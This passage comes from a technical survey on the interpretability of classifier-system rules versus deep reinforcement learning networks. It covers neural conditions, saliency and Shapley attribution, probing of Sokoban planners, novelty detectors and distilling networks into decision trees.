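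Other parts of the learner depend on readable conditions too. Covering normally builds a box around the new input. Preen and colleagues instead generate random networks until one matches, so the rest of the new rule's region is arbitrary. Evolution may also produce condition networks that never match anything. This is hard to tell from their weights, so the system gives priority to deleting rules that have matched nothing in 10,000 trials. Absorbing a narrow rule into a wider one is also harder, because networks don't have explicit limits to compare, as boxes do. Preen and colleagues ran their experiments without this step.

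Neural conditions are attractive mainly because their regions can have any shape, so they can follow the diagonal borders that boxes fit badly. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* points out that this flexibility makes rules take more computation to evaluate and harder for evolution to search. The reader may have fewer rules to read, but can't see where any of them apply.

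A large language model can cause the opposite problem, where the condition is easy to read but hard to apply exactly. Schönberner and colleagues describe ROIL, Tianrungroj and Iba's system for text-based interactive tasks, which uses natural-language rules and matches them partly with a language model. Anyone can read a condition such as "the cupboard is probably locked" (an invented example), but whether the system treats it as met depends on the language model's output, so readers could disagree with the system about when the rule applies.

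### One network for the condition and the action

In X-NCS, which Larry Bull and Toby O'Hara introduced in 2002, each rule has one network that determines both whether the rule matches and what its action is. Shoeleh, Majd and colleagues (2015) explain how this works in *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems*. The network has an output for each action and one extra output for "not a member of the match set". If the extra output is the highest, the rule doesn't match. Otherwise it matches, and its action is the one with the highest output.

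Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and consider one rule with these invented outputs:

| Input | Left | Right | Not a member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Matches, advocates right |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Matches, advocates left |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Doesn't match |

The rule has no fixed action, so its payoff prediction is hard to use. A prediction of 43 is the expected payoff of going right in the first situation and of going left in the second, so a reader cannot tell from the prediction alone what the rule does.

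Bull and O'Hara's system solved a small multiplexer puzzle, which requires single decisions, and a maze called Woods2, which requires sequences of actions. In 2025 Connor Schönberner and co-workers modernised the neural conditions and neural rules and tested them in XCSF on reinforcement learning tasks with sequences of actions. Their neural rules encoded the action in binary, so two outputs, for example, can distinguish four actions.

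According to Schönberner and colleagues' survey, both designs can improve on box-shaped conditions in such tasks. This matters because XCS has performed worst on long sequences of actions. But "can improve" doesn't specify how often or by how much, and an engineer would need to know both before giving up readable conditions.

### Readable rules over compressed inputs

A network can also process the inputs before the rules receive them. Each rule still has a box, an action and a linear payoff, but its numbers now refer to the network's outputs rather than the original inputs, so the rules are harder to interpret than they look.

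Schönberner, Mackensen and Tomforde's system for greyscale images used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn an image into a short code and rebuild the image from that code. They trained it in advance on images collected by another reinforcement learning method, and XCSF then learned from the codes. For each number in the code, the autoencoder produces a mean and a spread. Using the means alone worked at least as well as using both. Drawing the code at random from the means and spreads worked worse, which is unsurprising, since the same image can then fall into a different box each time.

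A rule in such a system might assign a certain payoff to moving left when the third number in the image's code is between −0.4 and 0.9. An engineer can check whether the rule matched and redo the arithmetic, but can't tell what about the image made it match.

The decoder helps somewhat because it can turn a code back into an image. Yatsu and co-workers, whose work Schönberner and colleagues' survey also covers, evolved classification prototypes as codes and evaluated the decoded versions. An engineer could similarly decode the centre of a rule's box to see a typical input. The box's limits are harder to picture, since images that differ in one code number may differ in several visible ways.

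Compression can also lose information that the rules need. If two images that call for different actions have the same code, no rule over that code can tell them apart. Retraining the autoencoder to handle new kinds of image can change what all the rules refer to, even if the numbers in them stay the same, because every rule uses the same codes.

Hidden quantities of this sort can arise without any neural network. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* proposes a system of simple rules, each with one interval and a straight line with two parameters. For $n$ inputs, it uses $n(2n+1)$ sets of rules that each take one input, and $2n+1$ further sets that take sums of the first sets' outputs. With eight inputs, that makes 136 sets of the first kind and 17 of the second. A reader can understand a rule about an input such as cement, but a rule about the fifth sum is harder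 to understand because that sum adds eight learned functions together. The paper reports competitive accuracy in many settings with 2% to 40% of XCSF's parameters. It explicitly makes no claim that fewer rules or parameters make the whole model more interpretable.

### Do the local experts still tell a reader anything?

Shoeleh and colleagues object that a system whose rules are entirely neural gives up the main advantage of rules, "the potential ability to produce a well understood rule set". Their survey describes a 2008 compromise by Dam and colleagues that kept interval conditions and used a neural network only to predict the class. This let each rule cover a larger region of the input space. The system needed fewer rules than UCS, a relative of XCS that learns from labelled data, and classified more accurately. A reader can tell from the rules which inputs each network handles, but not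 which class it will predict.

A population of neural rules may still divide a large problem among local experts, each with its own error record. Even if nobody can read the experts, the division might show where the problem changes. This helps only if the system keeps dividing the inputs and the borders depend more on the problem than on the learner's settings. The evidence on both conditions is mixed.

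In *Deep Learning with a Classifier System*, Preen and Bull (2021) tested whether the division improves accuracy. Their system learned to recognise handwritten digits using up to 500 rules, each with a condition network and a deep prediction network. As a control, they ran the same system with every condition set to match every input, so all the networks were global. The table gives the results for convolutional networks on MNIST and on USPS, a smaller set of digits. The growth limit is the largest number of units that one mutation could add to or remove from a layer.

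| Digits | Growth limit | Accuracy with local rules | Accuracy with all networks global | Time with local rules | Time with all networks global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 1 | 95.84% | 96.74% | 5,745 s | 6,768 s |
| USPS | 5 | 97.68% | 98.10% | 3,534 s | 6,919 s |
| MNIST | 1 | 97.58% | 97.98% | 20,349 s | 27,873 s |
| MNIST | 5 | 98.37% | 98.53% | 13,426 s | 41,080 s |

The global version had the higher average in all four comparisons, though the gap in the last row is smaller than its standard error. Dividing the problem into niches therefore did not improve accuracy on these digits, but it saved time because only the matching rules' networks had to run. Earlier versions of XCS, with more readable conditions that tested simple patterns of light and dark, had reached 91% on MNIST, or 95% with rotation. The improvement over those rules on this task therefore came from the networks.

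Sometimes one rule covers the whole input space, so the problem is no longer divided among rules. In one of Preen and colleagues' runs on MNIST, the best rule matched every input after 25,000 trials. In 2002, Bull and O'Hara had similarly found that a version of X-NCS for approximating functions was most accurate when one rule covered every input. The pressure towards general rules described earlier probably explains this, since a rule with a flexible enough network can cover every input without losing accuracy.

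Preen and colleagues also limited the prediction networks to 12 hidden units, too few for one network to reach the target error on the USPS digits. The system with local rules then had a significantly lower error than the global version (0.0108 against 0.0127). Dividing the problem helped here because each network was too small to handle all of it, so the borders between rules partly reflect the limit on network size and not just the handwriting.

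X-KAN provides the best evidence for the defender. Shiraishi and colleagues tested it on a function with one input and three pieces: $2x$ up to 0.25, $x^2$ from there to 0.5, and a sine wave above that. The function jumps at both borders. A single global KAN fitted a smooth curve across the jumps, but in its best run X-KAN located them and used three rules. The rules have interval conditions, so a reader can see where the relationship changes without understanding the networks.

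In these experiments, Shiraishi and colleagues also found that ordinary networks used as local models had a lower error than one global network on seven of the eight problems. To check whether X-KAN was more accurate only because of its size, they compared it with a single KAN that had as many parameters as 50 local ones. X-KAN was significantly more accurate on six problems, and the difference on the other two was not significant. But X-KAN trains many networks and keeps the best, so part of its advantage may come from this extra search. It took about seven times as long to run as a standard KAN.

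On realistic data, the borders depend heavily on the settings. Shiraishi and colleagues tried a version of X-KAN whose fitness rewarded only accuracy, not generality. On the concrete data, the number of rules rose from 7.9 to 17.4, while the error stayed almost the same (0.078 and 0.080). The number of rules also nearly doubled or more than doubled on most of the other problems, and the test error was significantly worse on only two of the eight. An engineer who interpreted eight boxes as eight kinds of concrete would have found about 17 kinds with the other setting, and would have had little reason to prefer either answer based on the predictions.

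These experiments all used supervised or unsupervised data. Schönberner and colleagues report an experiment on sequences of actions, in which Schönberner and Tomforde ran XCSF with box conditions and switched off the genetic algorithm. This left only the random boxes that covering had created, fewer than 60 on average. Performance suffered with linear payoffs, but with neural payoffs the random boxes did as well as the evolved ones or better.

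Schönberner and Tomforde concluded that the genetic algorithm could be improved, since random boxes should almost never be the best ones. Their result is also a reason for caution when interpreting boxes. A linear model can be accurate only where payoffs are roughly linear, so the borders of an accurate rule's box carry information about the problem. A neural network can adapt to almost any box, so a border may only reflect where covering happened to put it. The box still limits which states an update can affect, which helps an engineer trace a change in behaviour, but its border is not evidence that the situations on either side are different.

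## What can no longer be seen when one network estimates all payoffs?

A rule that uses a neural network to model its payoff still has some parts that people can read. With a DQN, the operator can read only the network's estimates, not the stored knowledge that produces them, which makes several routine jobs harder.

### What an operator loses

When a rule-based controller takes a wrong action, an engineer can print the rules in the action set and look for a bad prediction. Looking at individual units in a network helps much less because, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a network represents many more quantities than a layer has units. Each unit therefore mixes parts of several quantities, and each quantity is spread over several units.

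The cause of a failure can therefore stay hidden. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied a network that plays Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. When they altered the score shown on the screen, the agent earned less reward, usually because it died early. It had come to depend on the score, which doesn't indicate where the enemies are. If a rule base took the score as an input, its conditions would show this dependence, but none of the network's weights is labelled as relating to the score.

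Spillover between states also makes it hard to correct one mistake without changing other actions. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often training changes the action a network rates highest. In a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single update based on 32 stored experiences changed that action in about 10% of all states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Even late in training, when performance had stopped changing, each update still changed the highest-rated action in about 5% of states.

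Some of these switches do little harm, because they happen more often when the two best actions have similar estimates. They can also help during training by making the agent try more actions. A network stops changing if the engineer freezes its weights, but then it can no longer adapt.

A network's estimate doesn't show how much experience supports it. Suppose a traffic controller rates one signal plan at 43 and another at 40, where the 40 is based on hundreds of similar situations and the 43 on none. The controller chooses the first plan, and the operator can't tell from its output that the 43 is a guess. In XCS, each rule's update count would show the difference. The count is only a rough guide, though, because a rule may sample the situations it covers unevenly, which also lets overgeneral rules look accurate.

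Finally, a network's output does not show that a situation is new. Suppose a faulty sensor reports 400 waiting cars at a junction that has never had more than 60. If no rule's interval extends that far, the match set is empty and the engineer can log the event, whereas a DQN chooses a plan as usual. However, a rule for "more than 40 cars" would also match the faulty reading, so overgeneral rules can hide new situations too.

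### Which inputs mattered?

Attribution methods try to recover part of what is lost by measuring how much each input contributed to an output. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, a heatmap of the most influential areas. One way to make such a map is to calculate how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Another is to blur a small area and see how the output changes. A third covers up a whole object and compares the payoff estimates:

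$$\text{saliency of object } o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_{\text{without } o},\,a).$$

If hiding an enemy raises the estimate for "move left" from 43 to 50, the enemy's saliency for that move is −7. The covered pixels therefore affected the estimate, but we can't tell from this whether the network recognises enemies or has learned to avoid them.

Researchers often draw that second kind of conclusion anyway. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional experimental evidence. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

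Atrey and colleagues tested explanations of this kind by changing the game and checking whether three types of saliency map changed as the explanations predicted. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a well-known explanation is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The maps seemed to support this, because the tunnel was highly salient. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency didn't consistently follow the tunnel. It weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.

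In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomised it, fixed it or made it count down from 3,000. These interventions changed the agent's reward by different amounts but hardly changed the score's saliency. The correlation between the changes in reward and saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one of the results was statistically significant. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they couldn't show how the agent used it.

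The last test found no consistent relationship between enemies' saliency and their distance from the player over 1,000 frames. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their saliency. Observers had been mistaken in thinking that enemies were more salient when close to the player.

These tests covered two games and one training method, so they can't show that saliency maps always mislead. They also cast more doubt on the explanations drawn from the maps than on the maps, which may have measured the pixels' influence correctly. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps in reinforcement learning as mainly exploratory.

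Progress has been slow partly because nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network, so researchers can't check an attribution map against it. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow, and the program reproduces all 64 supported games exactly. Researchers could use it to test attribution methods on a complicated system that they understand completely. These tests would expose methods that fail on the console, but a method that passes might still fail on a trained network.

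### Dividing the credit for a payoff

Shapley values are a more formal kind of attribution. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here, the members are the inputs. The method starts with none of them known, reveals them one at a time and records how the estimate changes. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

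$F$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(C)$ is the average estimate when only the inputs in $C$ are known.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show what goes wrong when this method explains a value function. Their example is a small grid where the best move is always north. Moving north has a payoff of 8 in the two lower cells and 9 in the two upper cells, and the agent is equally likely to be in any of them. Take an agent in a lower cell:

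1. With neither coordinate known, the average payoff is (8 + 8 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 8.5.
2. Revealing the row first lowers the average to 8, a change of −0.5.
3. Revealing the column first leaves it at 8.5, and revealing the row afterwards lowers it to 8, again a change of −0.5.

The row therefore has a Shapley value of −0.5 and the column a value of 0. But the agent would move north and earn the same reward without knowing its row. The −0.5 is a correct explanation of the prediction, though an operator could easily misread it as meaning that knowing the row makes the agent perform worse.

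A perfect noughts-and-crosses player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function predicts 0 in every position. Every square then has a Shapley value of 0, even the two that show the player where it must block.

Beechey and colleagues solve this by hiding inputs from the agent, letting it act without them, and measuring how much reward it earns. This correctly gives the row a value of 0 in the grid. Their extended paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), distinguishes explanations of an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions. An operator who asks why a controller chose a plan needs an explanation of behaviour, but applying Shapley values to a DQN's payoff estimates explains its predictions.

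The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A controller with 12 sensors has 4,096 subsets of inputs, and for each subset the method requires an estimate of which complete situations are likely given the known readings. Sampling reduces the work but makes the result approximate.

### Which experiences mattered?

Training-data attribution traces a decision to the training experiences that shaped it rather than to its inputs. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) does this for agents that learn a policy directly. It compares the weight change that a stored experience would produce with the weight change that would make the chosen action more likely. If the two changes point in similar directions, the experience probably encouraged the action.

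*RL-IF* (2026) criticises such methods for relying on rough estimates and covering only one round of training. It asks how the result would differ if one experience had been left out, and follows the effects over several rounds. This is hard to answer because leaving out an experience could change what the agent does next and therefore what it learns from. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that two what-if questions with the same answer for a fixed dataset can have different answers when the learner influences its own data.

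*D'BEAST* (2026) traces a driving agent's decisions to logged experiences that brought a penalty. It replays the training log exactly, except that it leaves out either a whole update or only its penalty, so it doesn't have to estimate the effect of the omission. Because the log is fixed, the replay can't show what else the agent might have encountered if it had learned differently.

XCS doesn't keep a list of the experiences behind each rule either. But if the engineer has a log, the rule's condition and action show which entries could have updated it directly. That narrows the search before any retraining, although the rule also inherits values from its parents, and its targets depend on estimates for later states.

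### Finding a plan inside a network

A more ambitious approach is to examine the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a particular input. A linear probe is a simple model trained to use these activations to predict something a person understands. It calculates a score for each possible answer by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results, then picks the answer with the highest score. For example, if two units have activations of (1, 0) and the weights for "the box will go up" are (1, 2), that answer's score is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1.

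A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and watch what the agent does. The smallest change that raises the probe's score from 1 to 6 is adding (1, 2), which makes the activations (2, 2). If the network uses the information along the probe's direction, the agent should now be more likely to push the box up.

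Most of the detailed work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agents use a recurrent network, which carries activations from one step to the next. It outputs action preferences and one value for the current state, whereas a DQN outputs a payoff for each action.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, and their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The decoded plans became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

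Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent used these plans. Each test used 200 handcrafted levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. The researchers altered the activations to favour the long route and counted how often the agent solved the level that way. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

| Layer altered | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
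|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent uses the plans, at least on levels designed to have two clear routes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used hard levels and tried to change individual moves. Its probe for box directions had an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 86.4 out of 100. Altering the activations changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if success meant that any of the three other directions worked, ignoring moves that would obviously get the box stuck.

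The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 score of 72.3, but altering the activations changed the agent's action as intended in only 7.1% of cases. Without this second step, a researcher would have greatly overestimated how much the representation affects the agent's actions.

A negative result from the same study matters more for payoff estimation. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each possible plan and for a mechanism that compares these values, but found neither. The network may still compare such values in a form they didn't recognise. In XCS, the corresponding numbers can be read directly from the prediction array.

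### From probes to the mechanism

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a Sokoban network builds its plans. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations that corresponds to the board. They inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 store parts of the planned routes. For example, a high activation on one square of a "box right" channel means that the network's plan includes pushing a box right from that square.

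The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Several tests support this account. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels cut it by 41.3%. Altering the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but strengthening the weights that extend routes enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

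The account is still incomplete. The researchers couldn't find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels, and altering the channels for the agent's own movement worked in only 53.2% of cases, partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The route activations also resemble payoffs, but a high activation doesn't mean a high expected payoff. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, yet the activations don't fall as a route gets longer. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect first.

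Researchers are now applying similar methods to more practical systems. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to study a car's planning and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. The robot study above uses a sparse autoencoder, which converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, almost all zero. Ideally, each number tracks a single quantity, such as the action of the robot's gripper.

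### How this compares with reading a rule

Reading an XCS rule takes a minute and requires no experiment. Maier and colleagues observe that for simple models such as rule lists, the explanation is essentially the model itself. To interpret a network, researchers have to guess what it might represent, then collect labelled examples, train probes and test them by altering activations. The resulting claim has a success rate, such as 49% or 86%, and further training could make it out of date.

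The comparison is a little unfair to networks, because Sokoban is much harder than the tasks on which XCS has readable populations. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a general method the network uses to solve puzzles, and a list of local payoff predictions might never reveal such a method. But knowing the general method is of limited use to an operator who needs to find out quickly why a controller made a particular mistake.

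Automating the analysis could reduce the labour. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) uses Bush and colleagues' findings as criteria for judging whether AI agents can make such discoveries. Faster analysis would help with adaptive systems because their weights keep changing, but each claim would still need testing.

### Noticing a new situation

New situations are the problem with networks that engineers can best address, because they can add a separate warning system. They commonly do this by training several networks from different starting weights or on different samples of the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the networks' payoff estimates tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little.

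Suppose three networks estimate a plan's payoff at 42, 43 and 44. The average is 43 and the standard deviation is about 0.8. In another situation, they estimate 12, 43 and 74, which also average 43 but have a standard deviation of about 25. A single network might have returned 43 both times, without the disagreement that shows the second estimate is unreliable.

Disagreement between networks also partly replaces the update count. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) notes that visit counts work in small state spaces, while ensembles of networks have become the main tool for large continuous ones. But disagreement is only an indirect measure of experience, since several networks can agree on a wrong answer. Training and running several networks also takes a lot of computation, and both papers look for alternatives that need less.

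Other detectors monitor the readings themselves, or how they change after each action. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a DQN that lands a simulated spacecraft. One measures how far a reading is from the average normal reading. Another learns to compress and rebuild normal readings, and gives a higher anomaly score to readings it rebuilds badly. A third predicts the next state from the current state and action, then compares that prediction with the actual next state.

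Several detectors accurately recognised disturbed readings and sudden changes in conditions. Delayed readings and faults that depend on the agent's action were much harder to detect. A delayed reading can look normal because it was correct a moment earlier. XCS could miss the same fault, because an old but ordinary reading still matches ordinary rules. An empty match set reveals only readings that fall outside every rule's box. A detector that also monitors what happens after each action can therefore catch changes that matching alone would miss.

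*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) describes a detector that learns how states normally follow one another and uses a statistical method to set the alarm threshold, which gives a guaranteed true positive rate. An empty match set offers no such guarantee. However, the guarantee depends on the method's assumptions, and the detector doesn't show the operator what caused an alarm.

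The detectors in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark use only the recorded states, actions and rewards, not the policy's weights, so engineers could add them to XCS as well. Rules therefore keep only a small advantage in new situations, because an empty match set gives a warning without an added detector. Neither warning identifies a good action, so a person or a simpler, safe controller may have to take over.

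## Do rules extracted from a network explain it?

Engineers can distil an unreadable network by training a readable model, called the student, to imitate it. The student is usually a decision tree, in which each path from the root to a leaf is an if-then rule. Saulières lists only two works whose students are sets of rules. A small student is easy to read, but whether it explains the system's decisions depends on which of the two models makes them.

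### How VIPER extracts a tree

Much of this work builds on VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). The obvious way to distil a network is to record it at work and fit a tree to the log. But once the tree makes a mistake, it can get into situations that the network never visits, and the log has no examples of what to do there. VIPER therefore also collects examples while the tree is acting:

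1. Let the network play some episodes, and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Draw a training set from the records, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Fit a decision tree to this training set.
4. Let the tree play, and record the states it reaches. Label each one with the action the network would have chosen there.
5. Add these to the records and go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

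The weight of a state shows how much a wrong action could cost there:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the payoff of the network's own choice. Suppose a traffic network rates two signal plans at 43 and 40. The state has a weight of 3. In another state the estimates are 43 and −50, so the weight is 93 and the state turns up 31 times as often in the training set. The tree then uses most of its tests on states where a mistake could be expensive. The formula considers only the worst action, so adding a third plan worth 42 to the second state wouldn't lower its weight, although choosing that plan would cost only 1.

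DAgger, the older method that VIPER adapts, ignores how much a wrong action in each state would reduce the total reward. On the Atari game Pong, with seven numbers as input instead of the screen, VIPER matched the network's perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. VIPER's trees are still larger than they need to be for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which introduced OMDT. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, which is too many for a person to grasp at once.

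VIPER's tree also contains no payoff estimates. VIPER uses the network's estimates to choose training examples and then discards the estimates, so a reader can see which action the tree picks but not whether the next-best action was nearly as good. Saulières found only two tree-based imitators that reproduce the payoff estimates. XCS rules, by contrast, include an estimate for every action they cover.

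### When the tree replaces the network

If the engineer deploys the tree, the tree is the policy, so the path from root to leaf explains each decision exactly, whatever the network would have done. Agreement with the network matters only because it helps to produce a good controller. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) takes this approach to a balancing task, using a tree of at most seven levels. It tracks how closely the tree's outputs match the network's, but judges the tree mainly by whether it keeps the system balanced for 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes.

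Replacing the network with a tree loses more reward on some tasks than on others. In their pruning study, Ringer and Tokic also compared ten networks with their unpruned trees. The table shows the average reward for six of these pairs.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Lunar lander, separate actions | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
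| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (a walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees nearly matched the networks on the simple tasks but lost about half the reward on the two robot tasks. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) had already noted that an extracted policy performs badly when a tree can't approximate the expert well. More leaves may help. Bastani and colleagues kept 96% of the reward on HalfCheetah with a tree of 9,757 nodes, but their network was much weaker, and a tree of that size is too large to read in practice.

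Ringer and Tokic's most successful pruning method runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, and removes the least-used nodes in batches. It then runs the tree again and accepts the cut only if the reward stays above a set minimum. If a batch fails, the method splits it in half and tries each half separately. On the lander with continuous thrust, the average reward fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 163.5 with 126, then rose to 206.4 with 32. Results varied so widely between episodes that the dip may be partly due to chance. Even so, a tree of 32 leaves is small enough to read, and it kept 78% of the network's reward.

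On the other lander task, the tree did much better than the network, which Ringer and Tokic suspect had overfitted. The tree must choose differently from the network in at least some states, because identical choices would earn the same reward. These differences make it a better controller but a poor guide to what the network does.

A deployed tree also needs its own tests. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for a simplified Pong into a tree of 31 nodes, which played perfectly in testing. A program that checks logical formulas then found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth. The network didn't fail in this case, so the fault came from the distillation. Because the tree was readable, the researchers could find the region where it chose badly and correct it by adding one test at the top. The checker then proved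 that the repaired tree never loses. They could not prove this for the network, which may have other, undiscovered faults.

The main drawback for an adaptive system is that the tree no longer learns. When traffic patterns change, the engineer has to train the network further, distil it again and repeat the tests.

### When the network stays in charge

If the network keeps making the decisions, the extracted tree only describes them, and the description may be wrong. Exact extraction is possible for some opaque models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that turns a random forest, a large collection of trees that vote, into a single tree with identical outputs. But most extracted models only have to match the original on a finite set of examples. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of states in which the extracted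 model chooses the same action as the network.

A fidelity of 95% sounds high. Over an episode of 200 steps, however, it means about 0.05 × 200 = 10 disagreements. If the errors were independent, the chance of an episode with none would be

$$0.95^{200} \approx 0.00004.$$

Fidelity would have to be about 99.65% to give an even chance of an episode with no disagreements. Real errors probably cluster, because successive states are similar. If they all fell in one episode out of ten, that episode would contain 100 errors on average, and the commentary would be right throughout the other nine.

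Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted decision trees with a fidelity of 97.9% from networks that steer groups of five to seven simulated drones. At that fidelity, tree and network still disagree roughly four times per drone in 200 steps, and even the smaller trees had about 1,800 leaves each. Using the trees, a model checker estimated the probability of a collision at 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. Because the networks would fly the drones, Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the networks, and the results differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is reasonable evidence about how often the drones collide, though the simulation provides most of the support. It doesn't establish that the tree correctly explains any particular manoeuvre.

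### Where the disagreements fall

An average fidelity score can hide errors in the states that matter most. An ordinary tree-fitting program is designed to minimise the number of errors, and a test that helps only in a rare situation reduces that number very little. Dangerous situations are also rare in a competent network's log, because the network avoids them. Suppose a traffic network makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of which clear the road for an ambulance. A tree that has no test for ambulances can be wrong about all 20 and still have a fidelity of 98% if it matches the network on the rest. Yet an operator is more likely to ask about an unusual decision, such as clearing the road for an ambulance, than a routine one.

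Ringer and Tokic found the same problem when pruning. Some nodes that the tree rarely used were crucial for the reward, so their program checks the reward after each cut.

Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme case. With one choice of settings, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 19 positions. The best policy walks left and turns off just before the end, for a reward of 30. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy in every position except the turning, but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees with the best policy in only one position, yet reaches a different reward of 29.5. An engineer choosing between these two imitators by fidelity would therefore deploy the one that earns nothing.

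Many disagreements between the tree and the network are harmless because they occur in states where two actions have nearly the same payoff. VIPER weights states so that the tree's errors tend to fall in such states. This is sensible if the tree will replace the network, but if the tree is meant to explain the network, the weighting sacrifices correct explanations of some decisions to get others right. An engineer who wants explanations might do better to weight states by how often operators are likely to ask about them.

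Fidelity can also be high because the network usually chooses the same action. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 leaves chose the network's action in 78.3% of test states. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action. If it covers a similar share of the test states, the other leaves account for at most 10.4 percentage points of the agreement, so this leaf accounts for at least 67.9 of the 78.3 points.

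Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model picks each action. If a network picks one action in 90% of states and the student always picks it, they agree 90% of the time. But $p_e$ is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

### Right action, wrong reason

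A student can choose the same action as the network for a different reason. Suppose a network that controls traffic signals responds to the length of the queue, while its student tests the time of day. The two agree on ordinary weekdays, when queues build up at eight in the morning. On a public holiday no queue forms, but the student still predicts the rush-hour plan. Even on the weekdays, when its predictions were right, the student's rule was the wrong explanation of the network's choice.

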